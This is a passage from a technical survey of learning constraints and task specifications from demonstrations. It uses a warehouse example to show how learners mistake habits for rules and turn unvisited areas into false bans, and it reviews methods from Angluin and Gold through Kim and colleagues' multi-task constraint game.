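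Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of rules a learner can still identify from permitted sequences. Each rule needs a finite "tell-tale" set of sequences that it allows, and every tighter rule in the collection must forbid at least one of them. There must also be a procedure for listing that set. The rule "no limit on drops" has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of runs has a largest number of drops, and a limit at that number is tighter and still allows every run in the set.

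A fixed cap on states avoids the problem, because it leaves only finitely many rules and each of them then has a tell-tale set. For the real scanning rule and a cap of three, these four runs are enough:

- pick
- scan, pick, drop
- scan, scan, drop
- scan, drop, drop

No tighter three-state rule accepts all four runs. But competent staff have little reason to scan before picking anything up, or to scan twice, so recordings of good work may never include these runs. The four runs also eliminate only tighter rules. They all have an odd number of events, as does pick, scan, drop, so "any run of odd length" fits too and needs only two states.

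If the cap is high enough and the staff eventually demonstrate every permitted run, a learner that picks the rule with the smallest accepted set will settle on the true rule. It would never do so by picking the shortest rule, because "everything is allowed" continues to fit. Raising the cap indefinitely as data comes in would bring back Gold's obstacle.

Gold's theorem gives no error rate for a rule learned from 100 recordings, and people disagree about what it does show, especially about how children learn grammar (Johnson, 2004). It matters for constraint learning that Gold's teacher may delay showing a permitted sequence for any length of time, so the sequence's absence is never evidence that it is forbidden. A learner that can predict how often a permitted sequence should appear can use its absence as evidence, and several of the practical methods add an assumption that allows such predictions.

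### Searching for the smallest accepted set

Roy and colleagues add no assumption about the expert's goals. Their algorithm for automata uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions:

1. Start with the one-state automaton that accepts everything.
2. Ask the solver for an automaton within the cap that accepts every recording, accepts nothing that the current automaton rejects, and rejects at least one run that the current automaton accepts.
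3. If the solver finds one, make it the current automaton and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

With a cap of n states, the solver needs to examine only runs of up to n² events to check the last condition in step 2. The search ends because only finitely many automata fit the cap, and its result is always language-minimal.

Roy and colleagues tested this on 28 random automata with two to ten states, using 1,000 accepted runs from each. Their algorithm needed about a seventh as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's, which generates forbidden examples one by one, but the two took about the same time overall. The comparison covers only speed, so it doesn't show how closely the learned automata matched the originals.

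In their experiment with formulas, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 accepted runs from each of 12 common temporal patterns and capped the learned formula at size 10. The better of their two algorithms returned a formula at least as strict as the true one in five cases. In the other seven, the learned formula accepted some run that the true one forbids, so it was missing a constraint. The cap explains part of this, since two of the true formulas, as written, have sizes of 17 and 19. The algorithm also compared formulas only on runs of up to eight events. A full guarantee would require a run-length limit that grows doubly exponentially with formula size, so they gave it up to make the search practical.

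They also applied the method to 10,000 recordings of a simulated drone. One learned formula was that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. That could be a flight rule, a piloting habit or simply the way the aircraft turns, and permitted runs alone can't show which. Language minimality assumes that the recordings cover the permitted behaviour well, so whatever a tight rule excludes is probably forbidden.

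### Comparing experts with random action

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, score a rule by how much better the experts obey it than an agent that acts at random. Let q be the chance that random actions obey the rule. If all N demonstrations obey it, the score is

$$N\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

This is the same formula as for an unvisited place on the grid, with 1 − q in place of p, but the baseline is different. Scobee and Sastry use what a person who wants the reward would do without the rule, whereas this method uses what someone with no aim would do.

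If random actions produce each of the 27 three-event runs equally often, the real scanning rule has q = 14/27 and scores 0.66 nats per recording. The rule that allows only pick, scan, drop has q = 1/27 and scores 3.30. After five recordings, the too-tight rule is 14⁵, or about 538,000, times as likely as the real one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested rules that the same demonstrations obey, the smallest always scores highest. The probabilistic method therefore leads to the same preference as language minimality, and only the list of candidates keeps it from choosing the rule in the bottom row.

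In their experiment, that list worked well. A robot on a grid already knew that it had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. It had to learn from five demonstrations that it must also dry off before recharging if it has stepped in water. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, and the algorithm used their nesting to avoid calculating q for all but 172 of them. It found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. But the grammar could not express "only these five runs", so the method had little opportunity to make the worst error.

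Random behaviour can also be a poor baseline when outcomes depend mostly on luck. Kasenberg and Scheutz had earlier scored formulas by how many steps an agent would have to skip to satisfy them, compared with a random agent. In one test, an agent tried at every step to reach a good state and succeeded 1% of the time. The true formula was "always good". When the score used only the states that occurred, the true formula tied exactly with "always false", which no run can satisfy. As a result, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false". When the score used the agent's actions, all 20 searches found the true formula.

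Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, address chance differently, with a model in which the agent cannot foresee random slips. They tested it on six demonstrations of a similar recharging task, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping. The full rule scored 27 nats above "everything is allowed", and the runner-up, which omitted the ban on lava, scored 15. "Avoid lava" on its own scored −22, worse than having no rule. Adding it to the recharging requirement alone lowered the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to both of the other requirements raised the score from 15 to 27. Judging prohibitions one at a time could therefore discard a real one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open which candidates to score and how plausible each should be in advance.

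### Assuming that the expert saves effort

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) also uses a reward-seeking baseline. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, it treats any run that clearly beats the expert's as a violation. Better runs have a lower cost, such as distance travelled, and the rule they break is an unknown temporal-logic formula.

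The algorithm proposes a short formula that accepts the demonstrations, then plans a run that obeys the formula at lower cost. If it finds one, it adds that run to a list of examples that later formulas must reject and proposes another formula. It moves to longer formulas only when no formula of the current length works. If the planner always finds a lower-cost run when one exists, the algorithm returns the shortest formula in its search space that explains the demonstrations, provided there is one.

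This search begins with loose rules and tightens them only when they permit a shortcut, so its typical error is the opposite of Roy and colleagues'. It tends to miss rules that the expert's most efficient route would satisfy anyway. In one example, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal. The most efficient route on that floor plan passed the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so the demonstration would have looked the same without the rule. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the algorithm found a more efficient run that ignored the order, rejected its first formula and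 then recovered the complete rule.

In the warehouse, the scanner might stand between the shelves and the conveyor. Packers who want to save steps would then scan first even if no rule required it, so no number of recordings from that building could establish whether the rule exists. Moving the scanner to the far side of the conveyor would settle this, as would asking a packer.

Chou and colleagues also used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a seven-jointed robot arm to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it to a customer. The first formula left the order of filling and grasping open and required the arm to hold the cup level only once it reached the customer. The second required a level cup from the moment of grasping, and the third also fixed the order. Both demonstrations happened to pass through a marked hand-off area, but the learned formula did not include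 it, because passing through it did not make the motion less efficient. A learner designed to accept as few behaviors as possible could easily have made the hand-off area compulsory.

People are not perfect optimisers, so the method has a tolerance. For the arm, the tolerance was 0.7, so a run counted as a counterexample only if its cost was less than 1/1.7, or 59%, of the demonstration's cost. This test cannot detect a rule if breaking it saves less than 41% of the cost. A lower tolerance would detect more rules, but the method would also infer more false prohibitions from the demonstrators' ordinary inefficiency.

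### Templates and priors

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) limits candidate rules to combinations of clauses from three templates: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually happen, or one subtask must come before another. A prior distribution gives some combinations higher probability than others before any demonstrations are seen. For example, one prior arranges subtasks in separate chains, while another arranges them in branching trees and favours longer sequences.

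The likelihood again favours strict rules, because each additional clause doubles the probability of every demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. For the pick-scan-drop data, the real rule has one ordering clause, while the full chain has three: pick before scan, scan before drop and pick before drop. Each recording favours the full chain by a factor of four, so ten recordings favour it by a factor of about a million, which only a very strong prior could reverse.

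Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that treats all fitting rules equally. It favoured simple, uninformative formulas, so preferring strict rules helped in their tests. This preference works best when the demonstrations vary. In a simulated task where an agent had to visit five places in any order, the correct formula ranked first with ten or more demonstrations, because the agent's changing routes ruled out the false orderings.

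People setting a table vary less. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces of tableware. The true rule was to place the large plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With the chain prior, the correct formula was always among the top five candidates. With the tree prior, the best formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, an order that only four demonstrations broke. Shah and colleagues class such extra orderings as over-constraining but harmless, since a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly. However, a robot that can't reach the fork couldn't place the spoon without breaking the extra rule.

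## When does an expert's habit become a rule?

The learned rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon came from a habit of the people setting the table. Such errors arise when the nominal reward leaves out something the expert cares about, such as comfort, custom or effort. The expert then turns down options that score well under that reward. Because the reward is fixed in advance, the learner can account for these choices only by treating the options as prohibited.

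Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, acknowledge that it is difficult to say whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. They therefore assume that the reward is known. Their method finds the best policy under the current constraint, then raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's own cost within the limit, and repeats. They prove that an idealised version ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the expert, because everything else eventually becomes too costly. But if the staff have a habit that costs them half a second, a robot that produces the same runs has the habit too, and the learned constraint is what enforces it. (The proof requires that no other policy earn the same reward, so it does not cover an exact tie like the one at the pillar.)

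### More recordings of the same habit

At the pillar, each recording doubles the likelihood of a ban on the right compared with no ban. The factor of a million after 20 recordings therefore grows to a trillion after 40 and 10³⁰ after 100. But more recordings would eventually count against the false ban on the east aisle, because that aisle is merely unpopular and someone would be recorded using it.

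Whether someone eventually passes on the right of the pillar depends on how strong the habit is. Suppose the staff dislike the right-hand side as much as they would dislike h extra seconds of walking. Under the same exponential model as before, with one unit of reward per second, the share who go right is

$$\frac{e^{-h}}{1+e^{-h}}$$

| Strength of the dislike | Share who go right | Chance that nobody does in 20 recordings | Chance that nobody does in 100 recordings |
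|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 27% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 2 seconds | 12% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 3 seconds | 4.7% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 5 seconds | 0.7% | 87% | 51% |

If an expert only mildly prefers to avoid something, the recordings soon include an exception, and a single exception removes the ban from the greedy algorithm's list of candidates. But a strong preference may produce no exceptions in 100 recordings, while the evidence for the false rule keeps doubling.

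A learner that accounted for the dislike would be more careful, but the recordings would still give it little evidence of whether a ban exists. If nobody goes right in 100 recordings, that outcome is only about twice as likely under a real ban as under a five-second dislike.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

The clearest test with real people is the second experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and used the algorithm to infer which cells were forbidden. They learned the nominal reward, which was based on distance, from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle.

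With the usual threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but also banned three free cells. Scobee and Sastry do not explain these three, but there are at least two plausible causes. The volunteers may have missed the cells by chance. For a cell to be banned at that threshold, the model must have predicted that at least 9.5% of walks would cross it, and if each volunteer walked once, all 16 walks would miss such a cell up to 20% of the time. The volunteers may also have avoided the cells because people tend to leave some space between themselves and an obstacle. Recordings of an empty floor cannot show that preference, so a reward learned from them leaves it out.

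The algorithm also failed to mark some cells that the obstacle covered. Once it had banned a few obstacle cells, the model predicted so little traffic through the rest that banning them too would have barely improved the fit. Scobee and Sastry note that adding them would require a lower threshold, which could also add more false cells like the three. After the first few bans, a real obstacle cell and a cell that people merely avoid can have similar predicted traffic, and whether a cell passes the threshold depends only on that traffic.

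### Programs have habits too

Software engineers ran into the same problem with automata. Programs must call functions in shared libraries in a certain order. For example, a program that communicates over a network opens a connection called a socket, reads and writes, and then closes it. Few programmers write these rules down formally. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed learning them from working programs and called this specification mining.

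Their tool records a program's calls, groups the ones that depend on each other and learns an automaton whose transitions carry frequencies. It then deletes the rarely used transitions, on the grounds that "common behavior is often correct behavior". The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, describes the method as taking a vote. This can remove the occasional bug, but it can also turn a popular way of doing something into the only permitted way.

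Ammons and colleagues tested the tool on X11, a system that programs use to draw windows and exchange copied text. Under the rule they wanted it to learn, a program claiming ownership of the selected text must pass along the time of the event that triggered the claim. They learned a first automaton from one program and then checked 15 others against it in turn. Whenever the automaton rejected a program, an expert examined why. If the program was behaving properly, they added its recording to the training data and the tool learned a wider rule.

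Four programs passed immediately and 11 did not. Two of the 11 had bugs, three were harmless exceptions that used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol, and six failed because the learned rule was too narrow. Most of these six came early, since five of the first six programs added to the training data after the initial one had been rejected at first. X11 offers several ways to receive an event, and an automaton learned from one program probably required that program's way. Later programs worked differently, and the rule widened until most of them passed.

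The experiment also shows that frequency is a poor way to separate rules from habits. The last automaton had 27 states before pruning, and an expert who did not see the frequencies kept 12 of them. Automatic pruning gave a different result for five states. Two states that the expert discarded had likelihoods of 13% and 20%, while three that the expert kept had likelihoods of only 5%, 6% and 9%, so no frequency cutoff could have reproduced the expert's choices.

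Later miners looked for smaller rules of the form "b must follow a", such as "unlock must follow lock". Le Goues and Weimer reported in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009) that 90% to 99% of the rules such tools proposed were false. They blamed this on treating all code as equally trustworthy. They argue that finding one call after another in ten copies of the same fragment does not make the rule ten times as likely, because the programmer made the decision once. The same objection applies to 20 recordings of one person walking past a pillar.

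Their own miner uses seven measures of how trustworthy a piece of code is, including how often it is likely to run, how recently and how often programmers changed it, and whether it looks copied. They fitted the weights to rules that people had already labelled as real or false. They then compared two versions of the miner with an earlier one by Weimer and Necula and another by Engler and colleagues, on seven Java programs with 866,000 lines in total:

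| Miner | Real rules | False rules | Share false | Methods found breaking a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engler and colleagues | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| Weimer and Necula | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, cautious | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

This is a large improvement, but the cautious version lost many true rules along with many false ones. It found 20 real rules, while Weimer and Necula's miner had found 68. The labels also matter, because they provided information that the miner could not get from the code alone.

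One of the seven measures, whether the last person to edit a line was one of the project's main contributors, had no detectable effect. The most useful measure was how often the code was likely to run, which Le Goues and Weimer attribute to such code being well tested. Frequency is a poor guide for the pillar, because although running code often tends to expose its mistakes, passing the pillar on the left even a thousand times gives no information about passing it on the right.

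### A slow joystick

A habit can also come from the equipment. Many joysticks move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even a skilled operator produces slow, jerky demonstrations. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who know the task and do it as well as their controls allow. A robot that imitates their actions also moves within the joystick's limits.

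A constraint learner could make a worse error by inferring prohibitions from those limits. In one of the paper's tests, the expert can move only up, down, left and right, and follows the top row and right-hand column of a grid to the opposite corner. The robot can also move diagonally. On an eight-by-eight grid, the expert's route would take 14 moves and the diagonal only seven. If each move reduces the reward by one, the exponential model makes the diagonal e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely as the expert's route. If the learner's model left out the expert's movement limits, the absence of the diagonal from the demonstrations would count as very strong evidence that it was forbidden.

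Li and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the expert's actions and learning only how close each state is to the goal. A state that the expert reached k steps before the end gets a score of δᵏ, where δ is a number between zero and one. The robot earns reward whenever its score rises. This leaves the problem of scoring places where the expert never went:

1. A neural network learns the scores of the expert's states and then predicts the score of each new state several times, with parts of the network randomly switched off.
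2. If the predictions vary no more than they do for the expert's states, the method treats the new state as reliable.
3. When the robot leaves one reliable state and later reaches another, the states in between get intermediate scores.
4. All other new states score zero.

The third step allows the method to reward a shortcut that no expert took. On the grid, only this method found the diagonal. In a simulated maze where the experts could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, the robot reached the goal in every trial, averaging 100 steps. The closest competitor, which scores progress without filling in the gaps, averaged 113 steps. Direct imitation succeeded in 12% of trials. A real robot arm took 100 seconds to pick up an object using a policy copied from joystick recordings, and 12 seconds using the new method's policy.

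These results show how much an inherited limit can reduce performance, but not how to tell such a limit from a rule, because the method is based on the assumption that the robot may use every action it has. In the maze, all of the robot's actions exceeded the experts' cap. Li and colleagues say that their caps imitate real set-ups in which engineers restrict the controls "for safety and reliability". The same method would teach the robot to ignore a speed limit meant to protect people nearby.

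### Adding preferences to the reward

If false rules come from things missing in the reward, one remedy is to add those things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* does this for groups of experts with different preferences. The method sorts unlabelled recordings into groups, estimates what each group prefers, and adds a ban only if it makes the recordings more likely across all groups combined. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. If one group avoids a place out of preference, another group should be drawn to it, or the first group's estimated preferences should at least make its avoidance less surprising.

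The test used a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. Ten recordings came from a simulated expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. The method identified the water, but it also marked as forbidden several dry squares that neither expert had visited, including one near the top right corner. Separating the two preferences did not prevent this error, because neither preference gave an expert a reason to visit those squares.

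The bigger difficulty is that a flexible reward can explain real rules as preferences. Suppose an engineer adds "passes on the right of the pillar" to the things the staff may like or dislike. If the learner estimates a five-second dislike before it considers any bans, it predicts that only 0.7% of staff will pass on the right. A ban would then improve the fit by 0.007 nats per recording, far below the threshold of 0.1, so the learner would not add the false rule. But it could also explain why staff avoid the wet floor as a strong dislike of getting wet shoes, and then it would miss the real rule. To remove only the spurious constraints, a richer reward model needs something else to stop it from treating real ones as preferences.

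Learning the reward from an earlier period, as Scobee and Sastry did, has a similar weakness. Any custom the staff already had becomes part of the reward, provided the reward has a term for it, and only later changes show up as rules. A real prohibition older than the first recordings would count as a custom.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises constraint learning for needing the task and the safety goal separated in advance, and works instead with people's preferences, which mix several unknown goals. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, keep the constraints but ask people to rank groups of demonstrations. They report that their method infers constraints, including ones of different severity, more accurately than earlier methods. Rankings can add information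 that the warehouse recordings lack. If a supervisor ranks a run on the right of the pillar level with one on the left, and a run across the wet floor below both, the rankings distinguish the habit of passing on the left from the rule against crossing the wet floor. This works only if someone first produces a run on the right and the supervisor does not simply prefer the customary route.

### A price instead of a ban

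Another approach is to make the learner's mistakes less damaging. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) replace bans with penalties. They call these soft constraints, which here means that breaking a rule reduces the reward, not that a limit holds on average. The learned reward is the nominal reward minus the penalties, and the method raises the penalty on something whenever the model predicts more visits to it than the recordings contain.

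Glazier and colleagues convert a penalty R into the probability of a ban with this formula:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here σ measures how widely the rewards vary, averaged over the worlds with and without the learned penalties. A penalty of zero gives a probability of 27%, and a penalty of σ gives 50%. The 60% cutoff that worked best against the greedy algorithm is reached at about 1.4σ. The formula uses only the penalty's size, so a large penalty counts as a probable ban whether it comes from a law or a strong dislike.

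In tests on random grids, 10% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Each ordinary move cost at least 4 and each violation cost 50. With more demonstrations, the method made fewer errors of both kinds, and with the best tolerance it almost never added a constraint that did not exist. But the demonstrators were simulated agents whose only reasons for avoiding anything were the penalties that the method was meant to find, so they had no habits that could be mistaken for constraints. The paper leaves experiments with people to future work.

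A penalty for passing the pillar on the right has an advantage over a ban. If a pallet blocks the left-hand side and the only detour takes ten seconds longer, a robot with a five-second penalty goes right, while a robot with a ban takes the detour.

However, the recordings determine the size of the penalty only if they include exceptions to the habit. If one person in 20 goes right, the penalty that best fits the data is ln 19, or 2.9 seconds. If one in 100 does, it is 4.6 seconds. If nobody goes right, a larger penalty always fits slightly better, so the result depends on when training stops or on some other limit that the engineer sets.

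Penalties also weaken real rules, because a large enough reward outweighs them. Glazier and colleagues want this in some cases, such as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. This is less desirable when the size of the penalty is an accident of training.

### People with other habits

The X11 experiment suggests recording more varied experts, since programs by different developers widened the rule. The number of experts matters more than the number of recordings. Suppose 10% of warehouse workers habitually pass on the right and the rest always pass on the left. The probability that five randomly chosen workers all pass on the left is 59%, and recording each of them 20 times does not change that. With 20 workers, the probability falls to 12%.

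Variety helps only with habits that differ. Everyone in a building may share a custom because a sign once told them to, or because newcomers copied the others. They may also share it because it is a real safety rule. Imagine a second warehouse with the same layout, except that a door behind the pillar opens suddenly into the right-hand path. All the staff know about the door and pass on the left. Their recordings are identical to those from the first warehouse, so an algorithm that receives the same recordings, reward and candidate rules must give the same answer in both. Suppose a pallet now blocks the left-hand side and the detour takes ten extra seconds:

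| What the robot has learned | First warehouse, harmless habit | Second warehouse, dangerous door |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on the right | loses ten seconds | stays safe |
| A five-second penalty on the right | goes right safely | walks in front of the door |
| No rule about the right | goes right safely | walks in front of the door |

The ban seems better here, because losing ten seconds is much less serious than an injury. That argument weakens when a robot has learned dozens of such bans and can no longer reach half the shelves. More varied demonstrators could even make things worse in the second warehouse. A temporary worker who does not know about the door might pass on the right once without an accident, and the greedy algorithm would then discard a real rule.

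The week of recordings would have been much more informative if a pallet had blocked the left. Only 0.7% of staff with a five-second dislike of the right would take a ten-second detour to avoid it, while all staff who knew about the door would take the detour. One recording of someone taking the detour would therefore favour a real rule over the habit by a factor of about 150. On ordinary days, when the left is free, the same evidence would require about 745 recordings.

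## What happens where the demonstrations never went?

The east aisle is a different problem from the pillar. Staff didn't go there because no order that week called for anything on its shelves, not because they habitually avoid it. Kim and colleagues blame gaps like this for the overly broad rules that constraint learners tend to produce, and they fill the gaps with recordings of other tasks in the same surroundings. They start their argument by describing constraint learning as a game.

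### A game between a policy and a constraint

One player in the game chooses a policy and the other chooses a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the average total of a quantity f over a run of policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Given a constraint with cost c, the policy player looks for the most rewarding policy that is at least as safe as the expert:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)$$

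The constraint player then looks for the cost that best separates this policy from the expert:

$$\max_{c}\ J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$$

The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with any constraint from the list of candidates.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises r − λc. The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the expert's and falls when it does not.
3. Choose the constraint that best separates the expert from all the policies found so far, with a regularisation term that keeps the choice from jumping about.
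4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the constraint that does best on data held back for validation.

Step 3 uses the old policies as well as the newest one because, once the newest policy obeyed a rule, its runs alone would no longer provide evidence for that rule. When the constraint is a neural network, Kim and colleagues train it to output 1 for states from the policies' runs and −1 for states from the expert's.

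In the warehouse, the first policy crosses the wet floor, so the constraint player forbids crossing there. The next policy takes the main aisle, as the staff do, so the constraint player can no longer separate its route from theirs. The east aisle is slower, so no policy has used it and it remains permitted.

The game works well when the candidate constraints are simple. Kim and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot a speed limit of 0.75 and let the constraint player adjust only a single speed threshold. After ten rounds, the learned limit was off by 0.006. They also recovered a straight boundary across the floor. A single threshold applies everywhere, so unlike a flexible network, it can't produce a separate false ban in each place the expert didn't visit.

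### Why a little randomness closes everything else

Reinforcement learning algorithms often add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to keep the policy trying new actions. The policy then gives every action at least a small probability, and so has some chance of visiting every reachable state. This changes what the constraint player should do. If v(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, and costs lie between 0 and 1, the constraint player's score is

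$$J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)=\sum_s c(s)\,\big[v_\pi(s)-v_{E}(s)\big]$$

If the expert never visited a state s, v_E(s) is zero, so raising the state's cost from 0 to 1 adds v_π(s) to the score, however small v_π(s) is. The highest-scoring constraint therefore forbids every reachable state missing from the demonstrations, the outcome Scobee and Sastry had warned of for maximum likelihood.

Suppose the warehouse also has a safe 21-second route through a storeroom. Once the wet floor is closed, the exponential model sends about 12% of runs through the east aisle and 0.004% through the storeroom. By the formula, the constraint player should close both. But a real algorithm works from sampled runs, and a thousand of them have only a 4% chance of including the storeroom. Whether the storeroom is closed then depends on the regularisation and on how the network extrapolates from other places. Kim and colleagues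 acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits.

The same incentive exists for rules about order. Cho and colleagues use temporal-logic formulas as the constraints in the game. A formula's score is the share of the earlier policies' runs that it rejects, or zero if it rejects any demonstration. Rejecting a harmless run raises the score as much as rejecting a dangerous one. The search stops early only if a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every other run. The main counterweight is a penalty on long formulas, which discourages describing the demonstrations one by one.

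How often gaps in the demonstrations turn into false rules depends on the algorithm's threshold and on how much the experts cover. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tests a method that separates experts with different preferences. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, an average of 87% of the grid squares the method marked as forbidden were actually forbidden. It wrongly marked about 2% of the allowed squares, which looks better mainly because most squares are allowed. The error rate was highest with a single demonstration. With 20 demonstrations, it rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 squares to 100.

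It rose only slightly because the threshold prevents most bans on remote squares. The remaining false bans are therefore likely to be near good routes, where a robot with a different task would probably go.

### Ten tasks in one maze

Kim and colleagues' main experiment puts the four-legged robot in a ten-by-ten maze, with two blocks of wall filling 36 of the 100 cells. One block extends from the top edge and the other from the bottom edge, so a robot crossing from left to right avoids the walls by going under the first and over the second. The robot can walk through the walls, but each step inside one carries a cost of 1. There are ten tasks, one for each cell in the rightmost column, and each has two starting points, at the top left and bottom left.

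The experts keep out of the walls. The learner gets their recordings and the reward for each task, which increases as the robot approaches the goal, but it never interacts with the real maze. To map a learned constraint, Kim and colleagues averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and called the cell a wall if the average passed 0.5. Comparing their printed maps with the true one gives these counts:

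| Training | False wall cells, out of 64 open cells | Missed wall cells, out of 36 | Goals covered by a false wall, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Ten tasks separately, outputs averaged | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Ten tasks separately, maximum taken | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten tasks together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one task, the network found every real wall but also closed much of the top row and the lower part of the rightmost column. A robot that obeyed this constraint could not complete seven of the ten tasks.

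Averaging ten such networks amounts to a vote, and for any given goal, most of the networks learned from experts who had no reason to go near it. In the lower right of the maze, the only permitted way to the lowest goals is down the rightmost column, so the experts for four tasks pass through the seventh cell from the top, three pass through the eighth, two through the ninth and one through the tenth. The averaged constraint closes exactly these four cells and leaves open the fifth and sixth, which at least half of the experts use.

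Taking the maximum across the ten networks is worse, because any one of them can then rule out a cell. Kim and colleagues don't show results for the minimum, which would rule out a cell only if all ten networks did. The minimum would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it is the simple combination most like joint training.

In joint training, there is one constraint and a separate policy for each task:

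$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K>0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_i\big[J(\pi_i,c)-J(\pi_{E,i},c)\big]-\big[J(\pi_i,r_i)-J(\pi_{E,i},r_i)\big]\Big)$$

K is the number of tasks, and each task i has its own reward, expert and multiplier. The algorithm considers only constraints that none of the experts break, so a cell stays open if even one of the ten experts walks through it. After one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks. The final map agrees with the true maze in every cell, although Kim and colleagues call the recovery approximate.

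The experiment shows that pooling the data before learning can work much better than averaging the results afterwards. But the maze was a favourable case, because every open cell lies on a shortest route from one of the two starting corners to one of the ten goals, which gave the experts a reason to use all of the open cells. The test also used the same ten goals as the training, so it does not show how well the constraint would work for a new goal.

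In the warehouse, a single order for something in the east aisle would show the learner that the aisle is allowed. Orders for other shelves would do little to show that passing the pillar on the right is allowed, because the staff would pass it on the left whatever they were fetching. An order for an item just to the right of the pillar would help. The active method of Qiu and colleagues chooses starts and goals for this purpose.

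Other researchers have since built on the multi-task game. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it as a step towards functions that help a controller keep a robot out of unsafe states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the inferred set also includes states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure.

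### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give one condition for recovering the true constraint exactly and a weaker one for doing well on average.

Each expert can be described by a list of numbers giving the expected use of every state-action pair. The unknown costs form a second list of the same length, and the expert's total cost is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. If an expert would earn more by breaking the rule, its total cost is exactly at the limit, which gives an equation that the costs must satisfy. According to the lemma, exact recovery takes as many of these experts as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its own task and none equivalent to a mixture of the others. The equations then determine the costs up to a common scale.

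This is a lot of experts. Even simplified to 100 cells with four moves each, the maze has 400 state-action pairs, and the experiment had ten experts. The lemma also requires every expert to use every pair at least occasionally. An expert who never breaks a hard rule can't do that, because some pairs are forbidden. The condition therefore suits limits on average cost better than hard rules such as walls, and it does not explain why the maze experiment succeeded.

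Under the weaker condition, the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and the robot's future tasks come from it too. Suppose a false rule forbids what the expert would do on 5% of tasks. The chance that ten random tasks all fail to expose the rule is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 tasks, the chance falls to about 0.6%. When there are many candidate rules, at least one bad rule is more likely to survive by luck. For a million candidates, the same calculation shows that 328 tasks are enough to be 95% sure that every surviving rule forbids what the expert would do on fewer than 5% of tasks.

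Kim and colleagues' theorem also covers violations of the true rule, and its bound is looser:

$$K\ \ge\ O\!\left(\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\right)$$

T is the number of steps in a run, |𝓕| is the number of candidate constraints, ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. When the guarantee holds, the robot's average reward is at most 2εT below the experts'. Its average violation exceeds theirs by at most 3εT plus a term that shrinks with more rounds of training.

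The guarantee covers only the average across tasks. If one order in a thousand requires the east aisle, a constraint that closes the aisle barely affects that average and can easily satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the company starts stocking its Christmas goods there, because the tasks would then come from a different distribution.

### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

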